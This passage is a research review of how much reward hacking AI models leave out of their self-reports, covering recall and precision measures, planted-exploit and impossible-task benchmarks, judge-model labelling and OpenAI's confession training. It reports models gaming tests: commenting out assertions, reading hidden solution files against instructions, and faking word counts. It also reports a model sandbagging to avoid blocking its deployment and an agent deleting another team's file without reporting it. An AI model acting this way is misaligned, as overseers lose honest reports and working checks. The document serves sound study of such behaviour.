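# How much known reward hacking AI models leave out of their self-reports

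## Reward hacking, self-reports and what recall measures

Reward hacking is getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in a task or its grading, against the task's intent. The name comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program scores an AI model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the scoring has a flaw, training can reinforce behaviour that exploits it. Language models that write code and run commands now do this in training and in tests, and developers would like the models to report it. A self-report is anything a model says about its own conduct in a task, prompted or not. Researchers can measure how much self-reports leave out only when they know independently that a hack took place, often because they planted the loophole themselves.

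In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a simple case from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which a model repairs real past bugs in open-source software and unit tests (small programs that check whether code behaves as expected) grade the repair. In one task, an assertion, which is a line that stops the program if a required condition is not met, failed because some keys and values overlapped. The bug report suggested removing the duplicates. OpenAI's o4-mini instead turned the assertion into a comment, so that the computer would skip it. The evaluator wanted the issue fixed, but the grader checked only whether the code passed its tests, so the repair passed with the duplicates still there. Across 498 tasks, CAISI found five that o4-mini had passed by fitting its code to the tests in a similar way, and none for the four other models it checked.

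Evaluators often call this cheating. CAISI's overview, by Hamin and Edelman, divides it into grader gaming, as in the disabled assertion, and solution contamination, in which a model finds the answer somewhere it should not have looked, such as a newer version of the same software online. Both fit the definition of reward hacking. NIST's *Background*, an introduction from the US standards agency that houses CAISI, defines cheating by the evaluator's intent, so a run can count as cheating even if the model broke no written rule and did not understand that the solution was out of bounds. The category is therefore wide and includes hacks that a model might not think to mention. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from a non-profit that tests advanced models, cautions that the term is not strictly accurate here, because a model under test receives no reward for its score.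 Strictly, the behaviour is evidence of a habit that the model learned in training.

### Why developers ask the model

When a hack works, the tests pass and the score is high, just as in an honest success. This can greatly distort estimates of a model's ability. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours when detected cheating counted as failure, more than 270 hours when it counted as success, and 71 hours when the cheating runs were left out. The 71-hour estimate had a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours, and METR did not treat any of the three as a robust measurement.

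In 2025 METR caught several reward hacks by OpenAI's o3 because the scores were impossibly good. In one case, o3 was supposed to write a fast piece of numerical code but instead fetched the answer that the scoring program had already computed. But many tasks are marked pass or fail, so a hack can't be spotted by an unusually high score. Somebody has to read the record of the run, and METR found that telling a hack from a legitimate solution sometimes requires familiarity with the task and a careful reading of the code.

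Asking the model takes less work, and the model may have information that the reader lacks. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, point out that a model reporting on its own answer can draw on the internal state it had while producing that answer, including reasoning it never wrote down. They also argue that checking one admitted fault is easier than searching an answer for every possible fault. If o4-mini had written one sentence naming the disabled assertion, a reviewer could have gone straight to that line. How much work this saves depends on how often models make such admissions.

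### Three kinds of self-report

An unprompted disclosure is an admission that a model makes in its ordinary final report without being asked about misconduct. It is the only kind that reaches a user who reads only that report. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, gave eight models coding problems whose automatic checkers had known defects. The model's reasoning or code comments contained a complaint about the checking in 44.3% of 1,800 runs, while the submitted answer contained one in 11.8%. The second figure may overstate unprompted disclosure, because some runs included a reporting tool whose reply invited the model to note the problem in its answer. Complaining about a faulty checker is different from admitting a hack, but someone who read only the answers would have missed most of these complaints.

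Developers also test for plain omissions. One evaluation in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the model a task that would normally require web search, makes the search tool unavailable, and counts how often the model's final message fails to acknowledge that it couldn't search. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol left this out about ten times as often as its successor, GPT-6 Astra.

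A person or a program can question a model directly after it has done the work, and the wording of the question strongly affects the answer. After o3 had produced a plan to hack one task, METR asked whether the plan adhered to the user's intention. The model answered "no" 10 times out of 10, though on some other tasks it reliably answered that its hack was what the user wanted. METR already knew about the plan and referred to it in the question. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked more openly whether the model had taken any prohibited or suspicious actions, which left the model to identify the offending step in a long series of commands. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports that models did not consistently acknowledge their attempts when asked in this way. The two findings are compatible because recognising a hack that has been pointed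 out is easier than recalling it from the whole run and volunteering it.

A confession is a self-report requested after the model has answered. If the developer has trained the model to confess, the confession earns reward only for honesty. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method in which a system message asks for the report. The model then lists the instructions and constraints its answer should have met, judges whether it met each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. A separate reward model scores this report, and the score never affects the reward for the main answer. A model that hacked a test therefore keeps any reward from the hack and earns more by admitting it.

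Developers can also train models to answer direct questions honestly. *Self-report fine-tuning*, the technique in *Spilling the Beans* (2025), teaches a model to make occasional factual mistakes and then admit them when asked, in the hope that the habit carries over to more serious matters. A confession differs from the other kinds of report because it has its own channel and is rewarded separately. The admission rate for one kind of report is little evidence of the rate for the other two, since a model may leave a hack out of its final summary and then admit it a moment later when a system message asks for a confession.

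Chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before or while acting, belongs in none of these groups. The model writes it to get the task done, without being asked to account for its conduct, and the text doesn't have to be complete. Researchers can use it as evidence that a hack occurred, but counting it as a self-report would credit the model with telling people things that it only wrote while working. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which measured exploits by models with access to tools, found no explicit rationale in 28% of exploit episodes with visible reasoning. AISI likewise found that models often did not reason about the cheating step at all, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. Even an explicit rationale may not read like an admission. One typical example from the benchmark presents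 opening a directory of precomputed answers as a sensible way to avoid scanning hundreds of megabytes of logs.

### Recall, precision and the joint rate

Take a set of runs for which ground truth exists, meaning evidence independent of the self-report that shows whether a hack took place. Each run then falls into one of four groups. Let *A* be the number of hacked runs that the model admits, *M* the hacked runs that it does not admit, *F* the clean runs in which it wrongly admits a hack, and *C* the clean runs in which it admits nothing. Four measures follow:

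- recall = *A* / (*A* + *M*)
- miss rate = *M* / (*A* + *M*) = 1 − recall
- joint false-negative rate = *M* / (*A* + *M* + *F* + *C*)
- precision = *A* / (*A* + *F*)

Recall is the share of known hacks that the model admits, and the miss rate is the share that goes unadmitted. The joint false-negative rate has the same numerator as the miss rate but divides it by all runs, hacked or not. Precision is the share of admissions that are true. Suppose a model hacks in 200 of 1,000 runs and admits 150 of those hacks, and that it also confesses to a hack in 20 of the 800 clean runs:

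| | Admits a hack | Admits nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacked | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Clean | 20 | 780 | 800 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Recall is 150/200, or 75%, and the miss rate is 25%. The joint false-negative rate is 50/1,000, or 5%. Precision is 150/170, about 88%. Of the 830 silent runs, 50 contain hacks, about 6%, compared with 20% of all runs, so a silent run is less likely to contain a hack but may still have one.

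The 25% miss rate and the 5% joint rate describe the same 50 runs, and it is easy to quote the smaller number as if it were the larger. The joint rate equals the miss rate multiplied by the share of runs that contain a hack, and that share has nothing to do with honesty. If the same model hacked in only 40 of 1,000 runs and admitted 30 of them, recall would still be 75%, but the joint rate would drop from 5% to 1%. A model that hacked in 50 of 1,000 runs and never admitted it would have the same 5% joint rate as the model in the table, but a recall of zero. The 4.4% that OpenAI reported for its trained confessions is a joint rate, the probability that a model fails to comply and then does not confess, so comparing it with another study's miss rate requires knowing how often the model misbehaved.

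Hacking rates vary enough in practice to make a large difference to the joint rate of hacking and not reporting it. METR found an early version of o3 hacking in 0.7% of runs on one of its collections of software tasks, and in every run of one task from another collection. In Gomez's study, the rate was 23.6% when models had neither a reporting tool nor a policy against hacking. At 75% recall, a hacking rate of 0.7% would give a joint rate of under 0.2%, and a hacking rate of 23.6% would give 5.9%.

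The joint rate is a misleading measure of whether self-reports can be trusted, but it is useful to a company that wants to know how many undisclosed hacks will reach its users. Those users are better off with a model that hardly ever hacks than with one that hacks constantly and discloses it.

Recall is also harder to estimate precisely when hacks are rare, because its uncertainty depends almost entirely on the number of hacks rather than the number of runs. If a model admits 150 of 200 hacks, the usual 95% margin of error is about 6 percentage points either way, but it grows to about 19 if the model admits 15 of 20. At o3's hacking rate of 0.7%, a researcher would need about 28,600 runs to collect 200 hacks.

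High recall alone proves little, since a model that confessed after every run would reach 100%. Measuring precision, the share of confessions that are true, guards against this. False confessions do occur. *Did you lie?* (2026) questioned models about bad traits that nobody had trained into them, and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct claimed four of these, including inventing citations and promoting itself, on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models from Alibaba did so on 0% to 2.5%. Like the joint rate, precision depends on how common hacking is, but precision gets worse as hacking becomes rarer. In the table, the model falsely confesses in 2.5% of clean runs. If that rate stayed the same but only 40 of the 1,000 runs were hacks, the 960 clean runs would yield 24 false confessions against 30 true ones. Precision would fall from 88% to 56%, and reviewers would spend nearly half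 their time on clean runs.

Some studies combine the two measures in an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The figures in the table give an F1 of about 0.81. In *Spilling the Beans*, questioning models about hidden objectives produced an F1 of 0.98 for the trained models and 0 for the untrained baseline. An F1 near 1 requires both measures to be high, but a middling F1 could come from a model that leaves out much of its misbehavior (low recall) or from one that often admits to misbehavior that didn't happen (low precision).

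### What counts as an admission

All of these formulas assume that someone can sort reports into admissions and non-admissions. In its report on the bug fix, o4-mini might have mentioned only the act ("I commented out the assertion"). It might also have said that the result falls short of the task's intent ("The tests now pass, but the duplicate keys are still there"), or that the act was wrong ("I should not have done that"). Adding each of these requirements in turn makes the standard stricter, which can lower recall but not raise it. Suppose that, of the 150 admissions in the table, 100 also said that the hack broke the task's intent, and 60 of those called it wrong. Recall for the same model on the same runs would be 75%, 50% or 30%, depending on the standard.

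In practice, models name their attempted cheating much more often than they describe it as wrong. AISI scored the two separately and found that models described it as wrong less than half the time. Models that acknowledged an action often presented it as allowed, which AISI thinks may sometimes reflect genuine misunderstanding. Naming the action may be enough for a knowledgeable reader to find the hack, but an automatic filter needs more, because "I edited the test file" could describe a hack or a reasonable repair. Even researchers can disagree about which it is. Gomez counted every edit to a test file as reward hacking, but in 70 of those runs the model had also submitted a correct solution, and a reader who judges by outcomes would not call them hacks. Whether a model calls its conduct wrong is better evidence of how well it understands the rules than of whether a developer will find out.

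Barak and colleagues used a finer scale for OpenAI's confessions. A judge model, a language model used for grading, received a definition of the bad behaviour in each test and sorted the confessions into five groups. Confessions in the top group named an objective and said that the model had failed it because of the behaviour. The other four groups, in descending order, were for confessions that mentioned the behaviour without tying it to a failure, expressed uncertainty about whether it had happened, left it out, or denied it. When the model had misbehaved, only confessions in the top group counted as good.

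That strictness changed at least one result. On a test of sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance, confessions appeared to get worse after training. The researchers read the cases by hand and found that most of the apparent misses were borderline. In these, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but did not explain that it had done so to stay under a score that would have blocked its deployment. The most lenient standard would count these as admissions, though they omit the motive, which is what a developer would most want to know.

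The sorting also introduces errors. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) compared its labels with human readings, and the two agreed on 44 of 48 answer endings in one blind check. Its labelling method also marked 62 of 4,010 correct answers (1.5%) as admissions of error. At that rate, labelling alone would produce 12 false admissions in the table's 800 clean runs, more than half of the 20 counted against the model.

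## How researchers establish that a hack took place

To measure recall, researchers need a record of hacks that is independent of the model's self-reports. They can plant a loophole and log every use of it, set a task that no honest program can pass, write a hack into the record of an honest run, or have people or a judge model label transcripts. All of these methods miss some hacks, and some also count conduct that a reasonable reader would not call hacking. Either error can change the measured recall substantially.

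### Loopholes that log their own use

A planted exploit is a loophole that researchers deliberately put into a task so that they can record its use. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) gives a general method for planting exploits. The researchers start with an ordinary test environment, which they describe by what the agent (a model acting through commands) can observe, which actions it can take, how each action changes what it observes next, and how much reward it gets. They then add a wrapper, a layer of software that handles all of the agent's actions. The wrapper adds some actions of its own and contains a list of hacks chosen by the designer.

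Each hack on the list is a function *h*(*o*, *a*) that returns 1 if action *a*, taken after observation *o*, triggers the hack, and 0 otherwise. A run counts as hacked if any of these functions returns 1 at any step. The reward rule stays the same as in the original task. The agent can act only through the wrapper, so every action is checked and nobody has to interpret a transcript afterwards.

Roth and colleagues tried this on text games. In Wordle, the player works out a hidden five-letter word from coloured hints. The wrapper gives the agent a mock file system, with commands for listing folders and reading files, and stores the target word in a file one folder down. An agent can win by reading the file and entering the word, and the wrapper logs a hack as soon as the agent reads the file. Another planted exploit is a bug in the game's source code, which the agent can inspect. The bug makes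 the game accept guesses that are too short and fill in the missing letters correctly.

Across 21 games, the average hack rates of the 12 models tested ranged from 8.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. GPT-5.4 never opened a hidden solution but exploited the planted bugs in 28% of runs. A study that planted only solution files would have recorded no hacks by GPT-5.4, so it could not have measured that model's recall.

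Later in 2026, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni's *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* applied the design to Terminal Bench, a set of 89 practical computing tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Each task gained a folder named "admin" containing the reference solution and grading tests, as if someone had left them there by accident. Small monitoring programs called file watchers log every read or write of those files. A script can convert any task in the same format, because each already includes a solution and tests.

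The researchers ran five models with five versions of the prompt. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol opened the planted files in 34.5% of runs when the prompt contained no warning, in 15.9% when it contained a vague warning about hacking vulnerabilities, and in none when it said not to read the folder. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro opened them in 16.3% of runs even when told not to read the folder. The watchers recorded hacks in 359 of 2,183 completed runs. Gemini accounted for 159 of the 359, so recall pooled over all of them would depend heavily on how Gemini reports its hacks.

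Roth and colleagues call this record sound but not complete. Every flag corresponds to a real access, but an agent that fools the grader without touching the folder counts as not having hacked, so the reported rates are lower bounds. They chose a release of Terminal Bench in which 28 tasks had been revised after community review because it contains fewer unintended loopholes, though the watchers would still miss hacks that use any that remain.

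When a model hacks in a way researchers did not foresee, they count the run as clean, which distorts a study of self-reports. If the model does not mention the hack, the miss rate leaves out a real omission. If the model admits it, the admission counts as a false confession and lowers measured precision. Researchers who find false confessions should read those runs before concluding that the model made something up.

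A flag may also misrepresent what the model was trying to do. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may open a file out of curiosity and that a weak model may trigger a bug by accident. The Wordle prompt doesn't forbid reading other files. In the Terminal Bench version, a note in the admin folder is meant to signal that agents should stay out, but it only describes the files and their purpose. A command that searches every file in the working directory could also open the planted ones. If the model doesn't mention that access, the study counts it as an unreported hack, and measured recall is too low.

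Some of the recorded accesses are much clearer. When the prompt said not to read the contents of the folder, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 ran the solution script, reasoning that running a file was not the same as reading it. In a run without any warning, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 read a test file that contained a full reference solution. In its final report, the model named the file, said it had used it to match the required behaviour, and offered to redo the task without it. The model disclosed this hack unprompted, and the file watcher had independently recorded it. Roth and colleagues counted accesses rather than disclosures, but they released all their transcripts, so others could score the final reports for disclosure.

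### Tasks that no honest program can pass

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) could detect cheating without predicting how a model would do it. They took coding tasks from two existing benchmarks and changed the tests to contradict the written specification. For example, one task asks for a function that counts certain integers in a given range. The correct answer for one input is 2, but the changed test requires 3. The instructions tell the agent to follow the specification, to stop and point out any flawed tests, and not to modify the tests. An agent that passes every test must therefore have either broken the specification or modified the tests, both of which the instructions forbid.

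This produces a large supply of known hacks. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks that had been made impossible by changing one expected value, but only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks (self-contained programming problems) altered in the same way. The hacks varied enough that a wrapper designer would have had trouble listing them all in advance. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised the test and returned whatever it required, or that counted calls to a function so that the same input could give a different answer the second time. In one case, GPT-5 created an object that compared as equal to any string.

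Passing an altered test proves a hack only if the test really contradicts the specification. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the altered tests, and some of them did not work as intended. For SWE-bench, the researchers ran each altered test against the known correct repair and against one that changed nothing, both of which should fail. They threw out 8.8% of the tests with a single changed value and 3.4% of those with two conflicting requirements because one of the repairs passed. They could not do the same for LiveCodeBench, which has no standard solutions, so an honest program might pass a few of those tasks. The tests with conflicting requirements are safer in this respect. If one line of a test requires a function to return 4 and the next requires 5 for the same input, no reading of the specification makes a pass legitimate.

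A pass shows that the model broke the specification, but not that it understood this. Because the researchers count passes, they record an agent that tried to cheat but still failed a test as honest. The method also covers only one family of hacks, fitting code to tests. When Roth and colleagues gave the impossible tasks to four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, all four hacked 78% to 100% of them. GLM-5.2 hacked these tasks least often of the four, but it opened the planted files in Terminal Bench most often. How often a model hacks depends on the type of loophole, and how often it reports hacking could too, so recall on impossible tasks shouldn't be treated as a measure of recall in general.

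Precision is harder to measure with this method, because impossible tasks have no honest successes. For comparison, Zhong and colleagues collected 2,300 passing transcripts from the ordinary SWE-bench tasks and had judge models look for cheating in them. The researchers read some of the flagged transcripts and found real cheating in most of them. A study that assumed all the comparison transcripts were honest would have counted truthful admissions of cheating as false confessions.

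### Hacks inserted into recorded runs

*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, October 30, 2026) describes Meta's HackBench, which tests whether models can find hacks in long records of automated research. To build it, the researchers had GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 work on 13 machine-learning research tasks. They had hoped to collect natural hacks, which use flaws nobody planted, but in early experiments the agents rarely hacked when the instructions prohibited it. The hacks that did appear were of only a few types, such as made-up results and reporting only the best of several random runs. The finished benchmark has 169 transcripts, 41 with natural hacks and 128 with hacks that the researchers inserted.

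To make an inserted case, the researchers took a real transcript and had GLM-5.2 add commands that carried out a chosen type of hack. GLM-5.2 then edited the later computer output wherever the new commands would have changed it. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 checked whether the added commands really were reward hacking and whether the later output was consistent with them, and people settled disagreements between the two models. The labels are exact because the researchers know which commands were added. They can also choose the type and position of each hack, so they can include types that agents seldom produce on their own.

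HackBench gives an outside monitor the whole transcript of a run, typically more than a million characters with 264 commands, and measures what share of the hacking commands it identifies. The median transcript contains only one hacking command. The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, found 72.64% of the hacking commands on average, and 69.68% of the commands it named were correct. Every transcript contains a hack, so the scores don't measure how often a monitor would wrongly flag a clean run.

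They also don't show whether natural hacks are harder to find than inserted ones. Li and colleagues pool the two kinds in their main results, and since inserted cases make up 76% of the set, the average could hide a large difference. For example, Claude Opus 5 found 72.64% of the hacking commands overall. It could have reached that figure by finding the same share in both kinds of case, or by finding 50% in the natural cases and about 80% in the inserted ones.

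A split would need careful reading in any case, because the two groups were collected differently. GPT-5.6 Sol screened the transcripts for possible natural hacks, and people then audited what it had found. The audit could remove false alarms but not recover hacks the screening had missed. The natural cases are therefore ones that at least one strong model can spot, so a monitor's score on them probably overstates how well it detects natural hacks in general.

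Inserted hacks have a more basic limitation for studying self-reports, because the model that produced the original transcript never carried out the hack. Researchers could show it the edited transcript and ask what it had done wrong, but this would test how well it reads a transcript. It would reveal little about whether the model reports its own choices, and nothing about information it had at the time but didn't write down. Researchers could measure real confessions only in the 41 natural cases, and they would also need reports from the agents involved.

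### Labels from people and judge models

Unless the hack itself was planted or inserted, someone has to judge from the model's behavior whether it took place. Sometimes a measurement helps. *BAITBENCH* (2026), for example, plants a shortcut that works on public data but not on held-out data, so a large gap between an agent's two scores is evidence that it used the shortcut. In most other cases, people or judge models read the transcript.

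Identifying a hack can require an expert. Li and colleagues describe a case from the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. Agents had frozen parts of the model or stopped training the moment it reached the target. METR needed the contest's human maintainer to separate these brittle gains from legitimate optimisation, and few projects can get that kind of expert review for thousands of runs.

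Judge models cost little enough to run on every attempt, but how well they detect hacks depends on the task. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared a judge model, extra tests hidden from the agent, and automatic detection of edited test files on short LiveCodeBench problems, and checked all three against human review. The judge was highly effective when the hack was unambiguous, and the hidden tests added very little. Judges also caught 86% to 89% of the cheating in the LiveCodeBench part of ImpossibleBench. On the SWE-bench part, where a repair can involve several files in a large project, Claude Sonnet 4 caught only 42% to 50% and Claude Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%. A list of known hacks built with either judge would therefore have left out 35% to 58% of the hacks on those tasks.

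*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested models as judges on 517 synthetic transcripts, checked by people and covering 54 categories of exploit. The models found hacks more effectively when they could compare transcripts than when they classified each one alone.

Ordinary run records often don't show whether an attempted hack affected the score, and the label can depend on this. If an agent edits a test file and the evaluator restores the original before grading, the agent has attempted a hack but gained nothing from it. *BenchShield* (2026) examined 456 agent runs, found reward hacking in 314, and concluded that the ordinary records could almost never establish whether an attempt had affected the score. Establishing this required extra logging during the run. A study that counts attempts as hacks will find more of them than one that requires a higher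 score, and a model might well report failed attempts less often than successful ones.

Measured honesty also depends on whether researchers score whole runs or individual exploits. In the same data, 80 of the 314 hacked runs contained more than one independent exploit. A model that admitted one of two exploits in a run would count as fully honest if scored by run, but 50% honest if scored by exploit.

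### What missing and false labels do to recall

If a labeller misses admitted and unadmitted hacks equally often, recall stays correct on average but is less precise, because its denominator contains fewer hacks. The joint false-negative rate falls, because the unadmitted hacks the labeller misses drop out of the numerator. If the labeller missed half of all hacks at random, a true joint rate of 10% would look like 5%.

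The more serious problem arises when the labeller tends to miss the same hacks that the model leaves out. Let *r* be the true recall, *d*ₐ the share of admitted hacks that the labeller finds, and *d*ₘ the share of unadmitted hacks that it finds. Then

measured recall = *r d*ₐ / (*r d*ₐ + (1 − *r*) *d*ₘ)

Suppose a model hacks in 200 runs and admits 100 of those hacks, so its true recall is 50%. If the judge finds 90 of the admitted hacks but only 40 of the unadmitted ones, measured recall is 90/130, or 69%. The model looks considerably more honest than it is, and researchers can't tell from the data that the judge missed the other 70 hacks.

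Zhong and colleagues describe a task in which Claude Opus 4.1 had to stop a program from using outdated setting names. The altered test required the program to prefer the outdated name. The model complied and explained this as backward compatibility, meaning that older programs would keep working. Claude Opus 4, acting as judge, accepted the explanation and called the run legitimate. A model that has convinced itself of such a reason would probably give it in a confession too. The hack would then be missing from both the self-report and the list of known hacks, so it would not affect recall.

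Labels count as ground truth only if the labeller works from the model's actions and their effects, without seeing the self-report. In the extreme case, a judge that read the self-report first would flag only the hacks it mentioned, and recall would be 100% no matter how many others the model left out.

Wrongly labeling clean runs as hacks lowers measured recall, especially when hacks are rare. Suppose 8 of 1,000 runs contain real hacks, and the model admits all of them. If the judge finds all 8 but also wrongly flags 1% of the 992 clean runs, it adds about 10 false hacks to the list. The model correctly leaves these out of its self-report, but measured recall drops from 100% to 44%. A person could fix this by checking only the 18 flagged runs, whereas looking for hacks the judge missed would mean going through the other 982.

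### How few hacks the best models supply

Even perfect labels leave uncertainty when the list is short. Suppose researchers know of 20 hacks and the model admits every one. The measured miss rate is zero, but a model that leaves out a modest share of its hacks could easily get through 20 without an omission. If the true miss rate is *p* and the hacks are independent of one another, the chance of *n* admissions in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual one-sided 95% bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

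*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For *n* = 20, the bound is 13.9%. A model that fails to admit about one hack in seven would still admit all 20 hacks 5% of the time. The table shows the bound for other numbers of hacks and how many runs are needed to collect that many from a model that hacks in 0.8% of runs.

| Known hacks, all admitted | Upper bound on the miss rate | Runs needed at a 0.8% hack rate |
|---|---|---|
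| 5 | 45% | 625 |
| 10 | 26% | 1,250 |
| 20 | 14% | 2,500 |
| 59 | 5% | 7,375 |
| 299 | 1% | 37,375 |

The AI safety firm Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker reports how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, compared with 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. The tracker's summary does not give the number of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times.

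With one variant per scenario, that would come to 125 runs, and a single hack would give a rate of exactly 0.8%. The design must be more complicated, because 125 equally weighted runs could give 0.8% or 1.6% but not GPT-6.2 Sol's 1.1%. The number of hacks is still probably very small. Even 1,000 evenly divided runs would include only about eight hacks by GPT-6.2 Astra, and if the model reported all eight, its true miss rate could still be as high as 31%. The hack rates are uncertain for the same reason. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5's rate of 4.1%.

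The tracker measures cheating rather than reporting, but one of its cases involves an omission. An agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

The formula assumes that hacks are independent, so repeated runs of the same scenario provide less evidence than their number suggests. A model that hacks once in a scenario will probably do so again, and it may well describe what it did in the same way each time. In the Wordle experiments of Roth and colleagues, models played ten games in a row with memory of the earlier ones, and a model that had hacked once almost always hacked again. Twenty admissions from four scenarios are therefore weaker evidence than 20 from 20 different scenarios, and the real upper bound would be above 14%.

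Some tests no longer produce any hacks. Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 0.0% on an OpenAI test designed to tempt it into cheating on hard problems. Recall is undefined when there are no hacks to report. OpenAI cautioned in the model's system card that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

Researchers can elicit more hacks by changing a task's instructions or difficulty. On ImpossibleBench's LiveCodeBench tasks with conflicting tests, GPT-5 cheated 1% of the time when the instructions told it to stop and report flawed tests, and more than 85% of the time when they told it only to implement the function without modifying the tests. In experiments by Roth and colleagues, most models hacked more often in harder games. But such changes can also affect what a model should report. A model that cheats after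 being told to stop has clearly disobeyed, but under looser instructions it may treat fitting its code to the tests as part of the task, and so not as a hack it needs to report.

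## The view that trained confessions surface most misbehavior

Models do not reliably admit their hacks when asked. A developer can try to change this by rewarding admissions during training. Researchers at OpenAI think a model will learn to admit most of what it did wrong, even when its graders noticed nothing, if it earns reward for an honest report and loses nothing by making it. OpenAI tested the idea on a version of GPT-5 Thinking, one of its 2025 reasoning models, and describes the results as initial evidence. Two other 2025 experiments used different methods to train admissions, and in both the admission rate rose from under 10% to over 90%.

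### How OpenAI trains a model to confess

The model first answers a prompt as usual, and a reward signal scores the answer on many things at once, including correctness, helpfulness, style and safety. OpenAI blames much unwanted behavior on this mixture. Its earlier research found that some datasets reward a confident guess more than admitting uncertainty, and that models can become overly agreeable when training gives too much weight to people's preferences. Under such scoring, a model can get a higher reward by making a poor answer look good than by admitting the answer is poor.

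A system message then asks for the three-part confession: the objectives, a verdict on whether each was met, and any uncertainties. The objectives must include implicit ones, which makes it harder to leave out a hack. For example, an honest confession about o4-mini's disabled assertion would have to list removing the duplicates as an objective and mark it as unmet.

A separate reward model scores the report for completeness and accuracy, and nothing in the report changes the reward for the answer. Barak and colleagues compare this to an anonymous tip line that rewards wrongdoers for turning themselves in.

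OpenAI trained the model to confess 25% of the time, according to *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, a summary in ML Safety Newsletter from the non-profit Center for AI Safety. In those cases, the model performed the task but earned reward only for its confession. This separation guards against a known hazard of punishing confessed misbehavior, which is that training would favor models that misbehave and don't admit it as much as models that behave well.

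The reward model judges whether the confession is complete and supported by the evidence it contains, so it doesn't need ground truth about whether the answer broke a rule. OpenAI points out that a developer who knew for certain that a model had broken a rule could penalize the violation directly, without relying on a confession. Because it doesn't need ground truth, the method is easy to apply widely. Barak and colleagues want to include confessions in all of OpenAI's ordinary reinforcement learning, so that the computing power used for honesty grows along with the power used for ability. But the method rewards reports that convince a judge model, and those reports may be false.

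### Why honesty might be the easiest way to earn the reward

Barak and colleagues accept that a model could fool the confession judge as well. They point out that OpenAI would not need confessions if it had an unhackable reward model. But they claim that honesty is the easiest way to earn a high reward for the confession.

They imagine a coding task so hard that an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a hack has a 50% chance of fooling the grader. Hacking earns five times as much reward on average, so training pushes the model towards it. The model then has to report what it did. If a false denial would also fool the confession judge 50% of the time, an honest confession earns more as long as the judge can verify it more than 50% of the time. This may be easy to achieve, because the model can show exactly how it got around the tests. The difficulty of the task doesn't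 make confessing harder, since a model can admit to cheating on a task it can't solve.

The same comparison works for other numbers. Let *v* be the chance that the judge accepts an honest confession, and *q* the chance that it accepts a report that hides the hack. If an accepted report earns 1 and a rejected one earns 0, honesty earns more on average whenever

*v* > *q*

Barak and colleagues give two reasons to expect a high *v*. A model that did something wrong on purpose can supply evidence of it, and the judge only has to check the fault the model points out. They expect the most blatant and deliberate misbehavior to be the easiest to confess convincingly.

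But *q* may be high too, and it is highest for the hacks that are hardest to see. Suppose the judge would notice a certain hack only 2% of the time, so *q* is 98%, and would misunderstand or disbelieve 5% of honest confessions, so *v* is 95%. Concealing the hack then earns slightly more reward than confessing it. The model could do this without denying anything, by reporting a few minor faults and leaving out the hack. A judge that had not noticed the hack might give that report full marks.

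A developer could respond by penalizing omissions. If a caught omission receives a reward of −*k* instead of 0, concealment in this example earns 0.98 − 0.02*k* on average, and honesty becomes the better strategy once *k* exceeds 1.5. For a hack that the judge would catch only once in 1,000 times, *k* would have to exceed 49. Heavier penalties help only if the judge catches at least some omissions. The path-of-least-resistance argument is convincing for crude hacks, which a judge has a fair chance of catching, but much less convincing for subtle ones.

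A model might still admit subtle hacks if the habit of confessing generalizes. It would learn to confess on crude hacks, where honesty is rewarded, and then keep confessing even when concealing a subtle hack would have brought a higher reward. Reasoning about rewards can't settle whether this will happen, so the argument depends on experiments.

### A judge that was bad at counting

OpenAI tested the argument directly by training a model against a weaker judge model, which scored both the answers and the confessions. The tasks specified how many words each sentence must have, and the judge was not very good at counting. One user asked for a letter from a famous chef trying a new sport, in sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model printed "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence as if it had counted. In OpenAI's published English translation, the first sentence is marked "(12)"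 but has 11 words.

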